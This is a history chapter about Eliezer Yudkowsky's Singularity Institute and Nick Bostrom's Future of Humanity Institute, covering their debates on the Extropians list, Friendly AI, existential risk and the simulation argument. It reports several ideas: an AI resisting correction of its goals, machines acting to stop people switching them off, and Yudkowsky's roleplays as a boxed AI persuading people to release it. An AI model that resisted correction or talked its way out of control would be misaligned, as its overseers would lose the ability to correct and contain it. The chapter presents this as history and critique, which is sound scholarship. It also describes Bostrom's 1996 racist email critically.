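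## Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, 1996 to 2005

Eliezer Yudkowsky began by telling the Extropians that they were wasting their time. He then took his ideas about artificial intelligence to more specialised lists, much as the cryptographers had done with their finished designs, but he had to start those lists himself.

### A seventeen-year-old in a hurry

Yudkowsky was born in September 1979, grew up in Chicago, dropped out of school and mostly taught himself. He sent his earliest known message to the list on 9 November 1996, when he was 17. He probably hadn't been reading it for long, because in June 1999 he thought it had started in 1996, a mistake he would be unlikely to make if he had followed it in 1995.

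The message was about Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which godlike beings called Powers are sometimes taken by surprise. Yudkowsky found this ridiculous because he thought a real Power would see everything coming. He thought most of the list's discussions were just as ridiculous, because smarter beings would solve the problems in an instant. "Our sole responsibility is to produce something smarter than we are," he wrote. One subscriber called this attitude "rather Deathist", a serious insult among people who hoped to live forever. Yudkowsky partly accepted the comparison, since he declined to think beyond the singularity much as other people declined to think beyond death.

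In *Sites*, dated 18 November, Yudkowsky (1996) announced two essays that he considered of interest to "all humans on the planet Earth". "Staring into the Singularity" offered an interim meaning of life, "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The other was about improving human intelligence. In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) argued that any simple, major enhancement of the mind must have an evolutionary disadvantage, because otherwise evolution would presumably have produced it already. He believed that he had such an enhancement himself.

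Yudkowsky had a moral reason for wanting superintelligence soon. In an early essay, quoted in Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, he wrote that he had had enough of "a planetary death rate of 150,000 sentient beings per day". If a superintelligence could end death, that many would die for each day it was delayed.

In 1996 Yudkowsky wanted smarter minds of any kind. By 1998 he wanted to build superhuman AI as soon as possible, which is how people often summarise his early views. On 2 December 1996 he told the list to concentrate on intelligence enhancement, nanotechnology, faster computers and AI, in that order, because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design an AI. In 1998, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he published the first version of a design called "Coding a Transhuman AI", so he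 had evidently overcome this doubt. He also said in the December message that he expected to retire from the list shortly, but he was still posting there more than five years later.

### Hanson's objection

Yudkowsky expected progress to keep accelerating because a smarter being would be better at inventing still smarter beings. Hanson replied within the hour that this depended on how fast inventing them got harder. If it got harder quickly enough, each generation would take longer than the last to improve on itself.

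Yudkowsky answered on 16 November with a calculation. Computers were doubling in power about every two years. Suppose the researchers who design them also run on computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one year on the calendar. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Yudkowsky concluded that computer power "goes to infinity" four years after artificial researchers reach human level, no matter how hard it is to get smarter.

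The sum is correct, but it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one took three times as much work as the one before, the first would take two years, the second three and the third four and a half, so progress would slow even as the researchers got faster.

Hanson replied that "computer power does not equal smartness" and asked for a more detailed argument for the doubling. His argument was the stronger one. New chips also need factories and experiments, which don't speed up just because the designer thinks faster.

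The argument resumed in Hanson's 1998 debate on the singularity. Contributors were limited to 1,500 words, so Yudkowsky wrote a longer reply to Hanson, More, Bostrom and others, *Singularity Analysis*. More had questioned the assumption that AI would jump straight from human level to far above it. Yudkowsky now based his case on a particular design for a "seed AI", a program that would understand and rewrite itself. This was a better answer to Hanson than extrapolating from chip speeds, although nobody had built a seed AI or knew whether one would work.

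### "The Powers will be ethical"

The most important early criticism came from Tim Freeman, who had followed a link from the list to Yudkowsky's web pages. Freeman read the list only occasionally by then because it ruined his focus, so he sent his comments by private email. In *Interim purpose*, Yudkowsky (1996) forwarded the exchange to the list with Freeman's permission because he found it more interesting than anything else there.

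Freeman also wanted a singularity, but he thought people should make it as likely as possible rather than as early as possible. In his view, the suffering in the meantime was small compared with everything humanity would lose if it never reached one. He wrote that nobody had any idea how to build a stable transhuman society, "or even a stable transhuman for that matter".

Yudkowsky replied that the fastest path was also the most likely, because civilisation might not last. He thought that if the singularity hadn't happened by 2035, it never would. He believed the Powers would treat people ethically, and was "more certain of that than I am of the sun rising tomorrow".

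Other subscribers thought this sounded like religion. On 3 December Yudkowsky set out his reasoning, which went roughly like this:

1. People pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch.
2. These chains end in goals that evolution or upbringing supplied, and nothing justifies those.
3. A sufficiently smart mind would question all its goals, including the built-in ones, and look for a goal that justifies itself.
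4. A goal like that would be valid for every mind, so a superintelligence would find it and act on it.

He therefore advised against giving an AI anything like the Laws of Robotics, the fixed rules against harming people in Isaac Asimov's stories. He warned that such rules could backfire "in a major, major way". He wrote that if human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, then ethically speaking he didn't care "if we get ground up for spare atoms", though he believed that they did have meaning.

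The last two steps are weak. There may be no goal that justifies itself. Even if one exists, a machine can only judge its goals by standards it already has, so a machine built with a different goal might discover this one and still keep its own. Yudkowsky partly recognized this at the time. He wrote that the outcome depended on whether the true meaning of life could override a mind's built-in goals, and he spent much of the next decade on that question.

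### Brains, money and the Singularitarians

Yudkowsky was impatient with the list from the start. In November 1996 subscribers discussed contacting someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, but nobody did. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, wrote to the person himself. He recommended the group but explained that "the concept of actually DOING something is apparently foreign to these people".

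Yudkowsky told Freeman that he wanted about six more months to become famous before he looked for companions and venture capital. He thought that with the right people he could raise enough money to reach the singularity in five years at most. It took him almost four years to start an organisation.

Yudkowsky's first step was a new mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the singularity through practical work. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) described the Extropians list as "the original parent of this list" and its members, at their best, as extremely intelligent. But he had repeatedly heard complaints that it had too little discussion of what to do now, that none of the people talking had the resources to act, and that too many of the posts were poor.

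According to the new list's charter, Singularitarians had plenty of brains and not much money, so Yudkowsky would examine ordinary applicants closely but admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested. Anyone who broke the rules would get a "gentle referral to the Extropian mailing list". The announcement of 5 April 1999 correctly gives the launch date as 11 April. The charter gives it as Sunday 11 March, and Timelines repeats 11 March, but that day was a Thursday.

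The charter also excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a given future was desirable, so the people most committed to building a superintelligence were not supposed to debate on their own list whether it would be good. Members could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal, but they had to take longer arguments back to the Extropians list.

On 1 September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians who had founded the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, how large the first groups were and where the early money came from. He also asked how the institutes found volunteers, when they became non-profits and what their charters said. He added, "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know," but asked people not to take it as a promise.

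About two weeks later he told the Singularitarians about a long strategy document. He posted the finished version, *The Plan to Singularity*, to the Extropians list and two others on 1 January 2000. It proposed founding an institution, among other things, and he wrote that he intended to spend his life bringing about the future it described.

### Brian and Sabine Atkins

Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who later took the name Atkins. The encyclopaedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the organisation's present name) credits the Atkinses with funding it. Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur, the type of person the Singularitarian charter was written to attract.

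How the three met is unclear. The Atkinses belonged to the Extropians' circle in 2001. Brian complained about the state of the list that April, and in August Atkins (2001), in *LISTS*, invited subscribers to her own mailing list, PosthumanLounge, which she had turned into a dating list for Extropians. But both messages were sent after the institute was founded, so they don't show that the founders met through the Extropians list. They are at least as likely to have met through the Singularitarian list, given whom Yudkowsky was trying to recruit there.

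It is also hard to say how much other Extropians contributed. Yudkowsky (2001) told the list on 8 April, in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, that the institute could now take tax-deductible donations. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* reported the same news and called Yudkowsky one of Foresight's Senior Associates. He had rushed out a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" for a Foresight gathering in May 2000, so the Extropians were not his only audience, and probably not his only donors.

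Some people gave their time to the institute. In July 2001, Dmitriy Myshkin took charge of developing Flare, a programming language meant to help build the AI, and in 2002 Christian Rovner became the volunteer coordinator. It is unknown whether either man came from the Extropians list.

### From speed to safety

According to the encyclopaedia article, the institute's original purpose was to speed up AI, and it turned to the risks in 2005. Yudkowsky himself changed his mind earlier. Timelines gives the purpose on the institute's tax returns for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders wanted such an AI soon, but by the spring of 2001 Yudkowsky had written a long document about how to make it safe.

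The Singularity Institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. Philosophy for Life wrongly treats them as two organisations and claims that Yudkowsky abandoned the first in 2005 to launch the second.

Yudkowsky changed his mind gradually. In blog posts from 2008, he recalled that the change began as a precaution. He still expected a superintelligence to discover what was right, but he began to wonder what it would do if there was nothing to discover. He thought a careful designer should give it something decent to do in that case. As he worked on this backup plan, he came to see it as the main problem.

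Yudkowsky released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* on 18 April 2001 and version 1.0 on 15 June. "Friendly AI" was his name for AI designed to stay beneficial to people as it becomes more capable. The document's first main claim is that an AI would not turn against people out of resentment or a desire for power. Someone who gets punched feels like punching back because evolution gave humans that reaction, but an AI would have it only if somebody put it there. Yudkowsky therefore saw little point in treating the AI as a prisoner and designing better ways to restrain it.

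But the AI wouldn't automatically be kind either, which was a change from Yudkowsky's view in 1996. Its designers had to make friendliness its highest goal. Its other goals, such as gaining knowledge, getting more computing power or surviving, should matter only as means to that. According to the argument, such an AI could safely rewrite its own program because it would judge each change by whether it helped people. It would have no more reason to remove its friendliness than a kind person has to take a pill that makes them cruel.

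The programmers would almost certainly describe friendliness badly at first, which would be disastrous if the AI treated the description as an ordinary goal. Suppose they told an AI to make people smile, then realised their mistake and tried to change the goal to making people happy. The AI would have a reason to resist, because the change would lead to fewer smiles. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its description of friendliness as a best guess about something it didn't fully know, so that it would take the programmers' corrections as evidence and welcome them.

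This is a clever answer, but it replaces one difficulty with another. The AI needs to know what the programmers' words are evidence of, and how to tell a real correction from a mistake or a trick. If the designers get that wrong, the AI may be confidently wrong about which corrections to accept.

### A panel in San Jose

Version 1.0 came out the day the Extropians' fifth conference opened in San Jose, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The Singularity Institute was one of the conference's five sponsors and had published guidelines on Friendly AI the day before.

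The programme for Extropy Institute's 2001 conference lists a panel called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence", with Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg, Michael Korns and John Smart. It doesn't record what they said, but the title shows that the session was about making AI safe, and "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for that. The 1997 panel with Minsky had been about how suddenly AI would arrive.

Yudkowsky hadn't converted the movement, since the organisers still presented the event as a reply to technology's opponents. A second AI panel, on "Convergent or Divergent Super-Intelligence", included More and Sandberg but not him. Still, the conference gave him a public platform within a year of his founding the institute, when few other audiences would have taken the subject seriously.

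### What he later thought was wrong

Yudkowsky soon turned against his own document. In what he calls his "naturalistic awakening," which Timelines dates to sometime between 2000 and 2003, he fully accepted that a superintelligence need not follow human morality.

Yudkowsky criticized his younger self harshly in his 2008 posts. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he wrote that in 2001 he kept finding new reasons for the plan he already had. He was no longer sure that an AI would discover the right thing to do, but he never said outright that he had been wrong, and he still wanted to build the AI quickly.

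He also thought he had still been imagining the AI as a sort of person. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a moral thinker that can be started in the right direction and will understand what its makers meant. He later came to think of a superintelligence as a very powerful process for steering the world towards whatever its goals specify, without filling in anything the programmers forgot to say. He therefore decided that arguments in ordinary prose were not good enough and that the designers would need mathematical precision. He has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

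In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a different goal for the AI in an essay first called "Collective Volition" and later "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". The AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, then act on the wishes they would share. The proposal specifies what the programmers' corrections are supposed to be evidence of, but not how to build a machine that could work any of it out. It also assumes that people's improved wishes would agree enough to be useful.

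None of these ideas met a practical test. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003 and never built a seed AI.

### SL4

The Singularitarian list was for business, so Yudkowsky opened SL4 for discussing ideas. Its first message dates from 6 February 2000, a few months before the institute existed. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had devised for how startling a view of the future is. Virtual reality was at level one and the singularity at level four.

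In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) explained to the Extropians how SL4 differed from their list. SL4 was a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, its moderators stepped in when necessary, and its discussions were meant to cover advanced subjects rather than go over the basics again. These policies were a fair response to what people disliked about the Extropians list.

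The split was friendly. The Extropy Institute lent its server for SL4's first live chat, and Yudkowsky advertised the event on the Extropians list. The chat room soon had its own server. According to SL4's page about the room, at least a dozen people would be there at any hour, but someone who "thinks the Singularity is a kind of fish" might be among the strangers offering newcomers help.

Some Extropians took part in SL4 without leaving the old list. The clearest case is Wei Dai, who joined SL4 in 2002, about a year before he left the Extropians list, and stayed until 2008, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. Damien Broderick posted there too. When Dan Clemmensen mentioned on SL4 in January 2002 that he had lost his 1996 paper on how the singularity might come about, Broderick posted a copy he had saved (*Paths to the Singularity*, 2002). Later that year Yudkowsky twice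 played an AI trying to talk its way out of a sealed computer. Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, the Extropians list's long-time administrator, each agreed to let it out.

Most of the regulars seem to have stayed with the Extropians, since according to Tymes the busiest ones mostly carried on to extropy-chat. Someone who liked arguing about gun laws, cryonics and cancer vaccines had little reason to move to a moderated list about superintelligence, and could read both anyway.

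SL4 was more useful to the institute as a place to report and recruit. On 30 April 2003 Yudkowsky told its readers that the institute needed an executive director and some "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on rationality. That plan probably led to the essays on which he later founded LessWrong. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and Michael Anissimov took over advocacy a month later. In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and that winter the investor Peter Thiel began matching donations to it.

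## Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and the Future of Humanity Institute, 1996 to 2024

Yudkowsky built his institute outside the universities. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, two Swedes who knew him from the Extropians' circle, worked on many of the same questions at Oxford. Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute there from 2005 until the university closed it in 2024.

### Two Swedes on the list

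Bostrom posted to the list occasionally for a few years while he was a student in London. In *Apology for an Old Email* (2023), he recalled that the list had some interesting ideas and a great deal that was silly, mistaken or offensive, and he admitted contributing to every category. His earliest known message, from 1996, was racist and caused a scandal when it resurfaced.

His next known message is much more like his later work. In *Attractors and Values*, posted on 1 February 1997, Bostrom (1997) suggested that advanced civilisations might all tend towards some common state. He liked this "convergence thesis" because one could argue for it without knowing what the final state would be. In April he finished the first version of a paper, *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom 1997), which proposed a new kind of philosophy "whose aim is prediction". In both, he aimed to say something rigorous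 about the far future without guessing the details. But he may already have been writing the paper when he posted the message, so the list didn't necessarily give him the idea.

Bostrom also spent a lot of time on what transhumanism meant. In August 1997 he suggested it could be the doctrine that new technologies would make the world "extremely different soon". Another participant asked if any smart person understood the arguments for this and still disagreed, and Bostrom couldn't think of one. A year later Hanson (1998), in *Defining Transhumanism*, offered a similar definition and asked where to find people who expected enormous changes and thought they would be terrible. Within two years Bill Joy was in the news for holding that view.

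Sandberg was a neuroscience student who founded Aleph, a Swedish transhumanist group. Hughes quotes him writing in 1994 that transhumanism had no fixed politics and that people linked it to whatever they already believed. Sandberg thought the libertarian version had spread furthest because its followers were better organised. He spoke about improving memory and intelligence at the 1997 Extro conference, and his first subject at Oxford was also human enhancement.

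Bostrom and Sandberg both contributed to Hanson's 1998 debate on the singularity, which *The Transhumanist Reader* included in 2013. The debate is the closest thing to a list discussion in an academic book, although Hanson invited the main comments.

### A less libertarian organisation

In October 1997 a Dutch subscriber asked for a brief explanation of the difference between extropianism and transhumanism. Bostrom replied that extropianism included the political doctrine that "something like anarcho-capitalism is a good thing". In the same message, he said he was about to meet David Pearce to plan a British transhumanist association.

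Max More objected to this description. Bostrom apologised for it the next day, but asked whether someone could be an Extropian and support a world dictatorship if they thought it was probably the only way to stop a nanotechnology disaster from ending life on Earth.

More answered that such a person might support a dictatorship temporarily while looking for something better, but that an Extropian could not under anything like normal assumptions. He insisted that the Extropian Principles didn't require libertarianism. His example was an imaginary non-libertarian who preferred markets nearly everywhere but wanted taxes to pay for school vouchers and governments to act on global warming. This tolerance was fairly narrow, since she also opposed almost all regulation of business.

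Bostrom returned to the problem in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He argued that some level of technology may exist at which civilisations almost certainly suffer devastation unless they coordinate globally in the right way. He had asked a very similar question in 1997, but More's answer to it is unlikely to have shaped a paper published 22 years later.

Pearce, a British utilitarian philosopher, had argued in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He had his own doubts about the movement. He told Maitreya One (2017), in *Transhumanism 2017*, that he had associated transhumanism with "libertarian free-market fundamentalism" rather than "a welfare state for bunny rabbits". Bostrom wrote to him with astute questions about his manifesto and changed his mind.

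On 2 February 1998, Bostrom told the Extropians about the World Transhumanist Association in *Announcement* (Bostrom 1998). The association's stated aim was to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". Hughes dates the founding to 1997, when planning began. Bostrom later wrote that the founders wanted a home for transhumanists of every political persuasion and a more respectable movement, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier groups.

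The messages from the time support both reasons. In March, Bostrom posted a draft statement of values, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (Bostrom 1998), which described transhumanism as "politically neutral". The version Hughes quotes also advocates the well-being of all sentience, including animals and artificial minds, which was Pearce's cause.

The split was not bitter. Sandberg, More and Natasha Vita-More commented on the draft, and the Extropians put Bostrom on a panel at their 1999 conference. The association's journal published Hanson's work, and Hal Finney joined its editorial board. More than fifty people contributed to the association's 15,000-word FAQ.

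Bostrom reported in *WTA Update 2* (1998) that membership, which was free, had risen from 120 in May 1998 to 275 that October. He encouraged academics to mention the word "transhumanism" over coffee and said the movement needed to become "utterly mainstream". By February 1999 the association had 466 members, but Bostrom (1999), in *WTA Update 3*, was wondering how to get them to become active. He had concluded, much as Yudkowsky had, that a central mailing list was great for theory but poor for practical planning.

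The draft's fifth point warned that advanced technologies might contribute to a disaster or war that wiped out intelligent life. That concern had much more academic success than transhumanism itself, which never became a mainstream discipline.

### Existential risk

Bostrom developed this worry into a paper, which he presented at a Foresight Institute gathering in spring 2001. On 12 May, while teaching at Yale, he sent the list the abstract and a link (Bostrom 2001, *Existential Risks*). The founding paper of this research subject appeared in 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a transhumanist journal that his own association had started under another name. It soon found readers outside transhumanism.

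Bostrom defined an existential risk as a threat that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The harm would be global, unlike that of a car crash or a local famine, and humanity could not recover as it could after a recession or even a terrible epidemic. People usually learn to handle dangers by trial and error, but that doesn't work for existential risks because there would be no chance to try again after a failure.

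Bostrom sorted these risks into four classes:

| Class | What happens | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | A sudden disaster kills everyone | Someone misuses nanotechnology |
| Crunch | People survive but never reach a posthuman stage | They run out of resources |
| Shriek | They reach it, but in a very narrow and undesirable form | One uploaded mind takes over the world |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses what made it valuable | Competition favours colonists who care only about spreading |

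The classes show how much transhumanism shaped the concept. A world where ordinary people lived contentedly for another million years without ever becoming posthuman would count as a crunch, though many people would call it a success. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, two of Bostrom's later colleagues, proposed a more neutral definition based on how much of the future's expected value a disaster would destroy.

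In the paper, Bostrom thanks Hanson and Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, for comments, and he cites Hanson and Eric Drexler. Hanson's work on competition between space colonists contributed to the category of risks Bostrom calls "whimpers". This is good evidence that people from the list helped with the paper. But Bostrom also thanks the Foresight audience and the philosopher John Leslie, who had already written a book on human extinction.

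### The simulation argument

In his November 1997 reply to Bostrom, More mentioned Hans Moravec's suggestion that our universe could be a simulation in a superior being's computer. More gave the idea no credence but couldn't rule it out. So Bostrom had come across it on the list, if not earlier, about six years before he published "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" in 2003.

His contribution was an argument about numbers. A posthuman civilisation might have enough computing power to simulate its ancestors in full detail, complete with conscious minds, a huge number of times. If many civilisations did this, simulated people would vastly outnumber the original ones. Bostrom concluded that at least one of these statements is true:

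1. Almost all civilisations like ours die out before they become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run many simulations of their ancestors.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Suppose that a fraction *f* of civilisations like ours become posthuman, and that each of those runs *N* simulations on average. If every simulation contains about as many people as one real history, the share of people who are simulated is:

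*f* × *N* ÷ (*f* × *N* + 1)

If only one civilisation in a thousand gets that far, but each of those runs a million simulations, *f* × *N* is 1,000 and about 99.9% of people are simulated. The share is small only if *f* or *N* is tiny, which gives the first or second statement.

Bostrom didn't claim to know which of the three statements was true, but popular versions usually keep only the third. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a journalist's book about people who study disasters, Ough (2025) describes the paper as advancing the theory that we might be living in a simulation. The argument assumes that a computer could be conscious, and that people with no other evidence should treat themselves as a random pick from everyone with experiences like theirs. Someone who rejects either assumption need not accept the conclusion.

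The list has a stronger claim to have influenced Bostrom's simulation argument than his work on existential risk. Bostrom thanks Hanson, Finney, Yudkowsky and Robert Bradbury for comments on the paper. To estimate how much computing power a posthuman civilisation could have, he took his figure for a planet-sized computer from Bradbury's work on the Matrioshka brain. He also cites Hanson's earlier paper on how to behave if you might be in a simulation. Several Extropians helped him work out the details, though they didn't invent the question.

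### James Martin's money

By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy at Oxford. His colleague Julian Savulescu told him that James Martin, a wealthy technology author who lived on a private island in Bermuda, was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraisers. According to institute legend, he charmed Martin over dinner by talking earnestly about human extinction, but Ough reports that Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when.

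In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, its largest donation up to then. The Future of Humanity Institute got a very small part of it, enough for a few people for three years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, lists the main sources of money:

| Source | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Martin's school at Oxford | £2.5 million | 2006–2014 |
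| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
| Private donors | £0.76 million | Before 2016 |
| Open Philanthropy | £14.9 million | 2017 and 2018 |

Open Philanthropy, a foundation inspired by effective altruism, pledged more than three times as much as the other three combined. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. The institute also received a European grant of €2 million, and its researchers won $1.8 million in a 2015 round of AI safety grants.

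Sandberg, who had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, was one of the first researchers Bostrom hired. At his interview in July 2005, he explained some neuroscience to the philosophers and showed that he could design websites. He started in January 2006 and moved into the same house as Bostrom, which belonged to the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Bostrom had known Sandberg's thinking for years through the Extropians, which probably helped, but Sandberg was also well qualified.

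Drexler, who popularized nanotechnology in the 1980s, joined the institute later. Ough calls him an early hire but gives no date, and a photograph in the final report shows him at a seminar there in May 2012. Hanson was a research associate.

Toby Ord had no known connection to the list. He was a computer scientist turned philosopher who came to the institute through Peter Singer's argument that someone who would ruin a coat to save a drowning child should give the price of the coat to save a child far away. Ord pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance and helped found effective altruism. Ough credits four senior researchers with setting the institute's tone. Bostrom and Sandberg had posted on the list, Drexler was an associate of the movement, and Ord was an outsider.

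The outsiders soon made up most of the staff. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey joined in 2011 and 2012 to work on AI safety, and Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance. The staff reached about forty just before the pandemic.

### From enhancement to *Superintelligence*

The European Union paid for the institute's first big project, which was on the ethics of improving human thinking. From November 2005 to July 2007, the small staff produced 40 journal papers and five books. Sandberg admits that some of this was less relevant work they did to pay the bills.

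Other early work was closer to the list's interests. In 2007 the institute held a workshop on copying a human brain into a computer, and the next year Sandberg and Bostrom published a "roadmap" of the technology this would require. They described scanning a brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons and running a model of that network on a computer. Extropians had discussed this idea for years under the name "uploading", and the roadmap broke it down into engineering problems.

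In 2008 Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book covering dangers from asteroids to totalitarian government, and the institute held a conference on the subject at which Yudkowsky spoke.

In a 2010 paper, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom described an "anthropic shadow" over the history of disasters. If a certain kind of asteroid strike in the past million years would have prevented humans from evolving, nobody will ever find traces of one from that period, however common such strikes are, because no humans would exist to look for them. Counting past disasters can therefore make the danger seem smaller than it is.

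Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand pointed out a different problem with very small risks, which is that the argument behind an estimate may be wrong. Suppose physicists calculate a one in a billion chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the Earth. If there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument contains a serious mistake, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does, the total risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the physicists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The three researchers found flaws in earlier safety assessments of accelerators, though this doesn't mean the machines were dangerous.

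Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI got out of hand and took over the whole project. He circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011 and published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Its central argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence and goals are separate, so a brilliant machine could have a worthless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.
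2. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.
3. A machine that improves itself might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it.
4. People therefore need to know how to control such a machine before anyone builds one.

The first step contradicts what Yudkowsky told the Extropians in 1996, when he was certain that superintelligent beings would be ethical. By 2014 he and Bostrom both accepted this step, and the book discusses his "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" as a possible goal for the machine. The third step resembles the claim about runaway progress that Hanson had disputed on the list.

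*Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Sam Altman, who helped found OpenAI soon afterwards, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015.

Some researchers think the book described the wrong kind of AI. Seth Baum, who works on global risks, told Ough that AI seemed to be heading towards many systems, whereas Bostrom had described a single one that takes over the world. Baum thought it a little harsh to call this a mistake, since most of the technology didn't exist when Bostrom was writing, and he said Bostrom might still turn out to be right. The objection also doesn't affect the first two steps, which apply to many machines as well as to one.

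Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, was much more critical. She told Ough that a good part of its research was poor and might even have made people worse at understanding global risks. She thought it was a mistake to study AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers when the same institutions and incentives often produce all of them. The institute's staff usually replied that a small group could do little about such large causes.

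### The 1996 message

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that someone was searching the Extropians' archive for embarrassing material. Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement, had found a message Bostrom sent in 1996, when he was 23. Longtermism is the view that protecting and improving the distant future is a key moral priority, and Bostrom's work had helped to inspire it. Bostrom published the message himself on 9 January, with an apology, and Sandberg posted a link on Twitter for him.

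Bostrom had sent the message to a thread about offensive ways of communicating. He wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, then said he liked that sentence and thought it was true. He added that this didn't mean he disliked black people or thought it right to treat them badly. He then used a racial slur to show how he thought most people would hear the sentence.

In the apology, Bostrom called the message "disgusting", repudiated it completely and said that he had also apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He wrote that unequal access to education, food and health care unfairly led to differences in people's abilities. He said that whether genes also contributed to differences between groups was outside his area of expertise, and he left the question to others. He denied supporting eugenics in the usual sense of the word, but favoured giving parents wide choice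 over genetic screening and some enhancements.

His statement that the message did not represent his views "then or now" is hard to accept, because he wrote in 1996 that he believed the claim about intelligence.

Many readers thought the apology made things worse. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, found it terribly written and suspected it was mainly damage control. The commenter also took Bostrom's refusal to answer the question about genes as a hint that he might still hold the old view. The encyclopaedia article *Nick Bostrom* reports that the chair of Oxford's philosophy faculty board told students she was "appalled and upset" by the message.

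Critics also used the message against longtermism as a whole. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* pointed to Bostrom's concern about "dysgenic pressures", the idea that humanity might become less intelligent if less intelligent people had more children. He had listed this among the crunches in his 2002 paper but played the danger down, arguing that measured intelligence had been rising and that genetic technology would arrive long before evolution could have much effect. The passage gives critics a fair reason to ask how he thought about heredity, but it doesn't show that racism was the motive for studying human extinction.

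Oxford suspended Bostrom during an investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues. On 10 August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist or think that he held racist views, and that it believed his apology was sincere. He then returned to work.

### Why Oxford closed the institute

The institute's conflict with the university began well before anyone found the message. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring staff or raising money, and as a result much of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant from 2018 remained unspent.

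Bostrom's staff blamed bureaucracy. Getting one small grant into the institute's account took 308 emails after both the funder and the university had approved it, and one administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to that number of emails. During the pandemic, Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a successful forecasting project to warn countries about second waves. A donor offered the money, but Oxford's rules made it too difficult to accept, and the expansion never happened.

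Others thought the institute was partly to blame. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped manage it, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In August 2021 Cotton-Barratt resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's ideas but said he delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but complained that it set the institute back about a year.

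The faculty wanted papers in prestigious philosophy journals, while the institute wanted ideas that might improve the world. By then the institute was larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff weren't philosophers. Its links to effective altruism became a liability in late 2022, when the cryptocurrency business of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest donors, collapsed in a fraud.

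In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of this in March 2024, when an IT worker asked him to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, blaming "increasing administrative headwinds" in its farewell statement. Staff had predicted almost exactly this outcome in a brainstorming session in 2019, though detractors joked that the institute had failed to foresee its own end.

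Oxford said only that it regularly reviewed how to organise its research, had decided to close the institute and recognised its contribution. Bostrom told Ough that the university had cited a lack of capacity to manage the institute and denied that the 1996 message played any part. Oxford has not contradicted him. The message can't have caused the hiring freeze, which came more than two years before the scandal. It may still have lost the institute allies when it needed them, and the suspension left it without a director for seven months. *End of the Future of Humanity*, published in Biopolitical Times by a group critical of human genetic enhancement, welcomed the closure and called the institute's ideas "pernicious ideologies".

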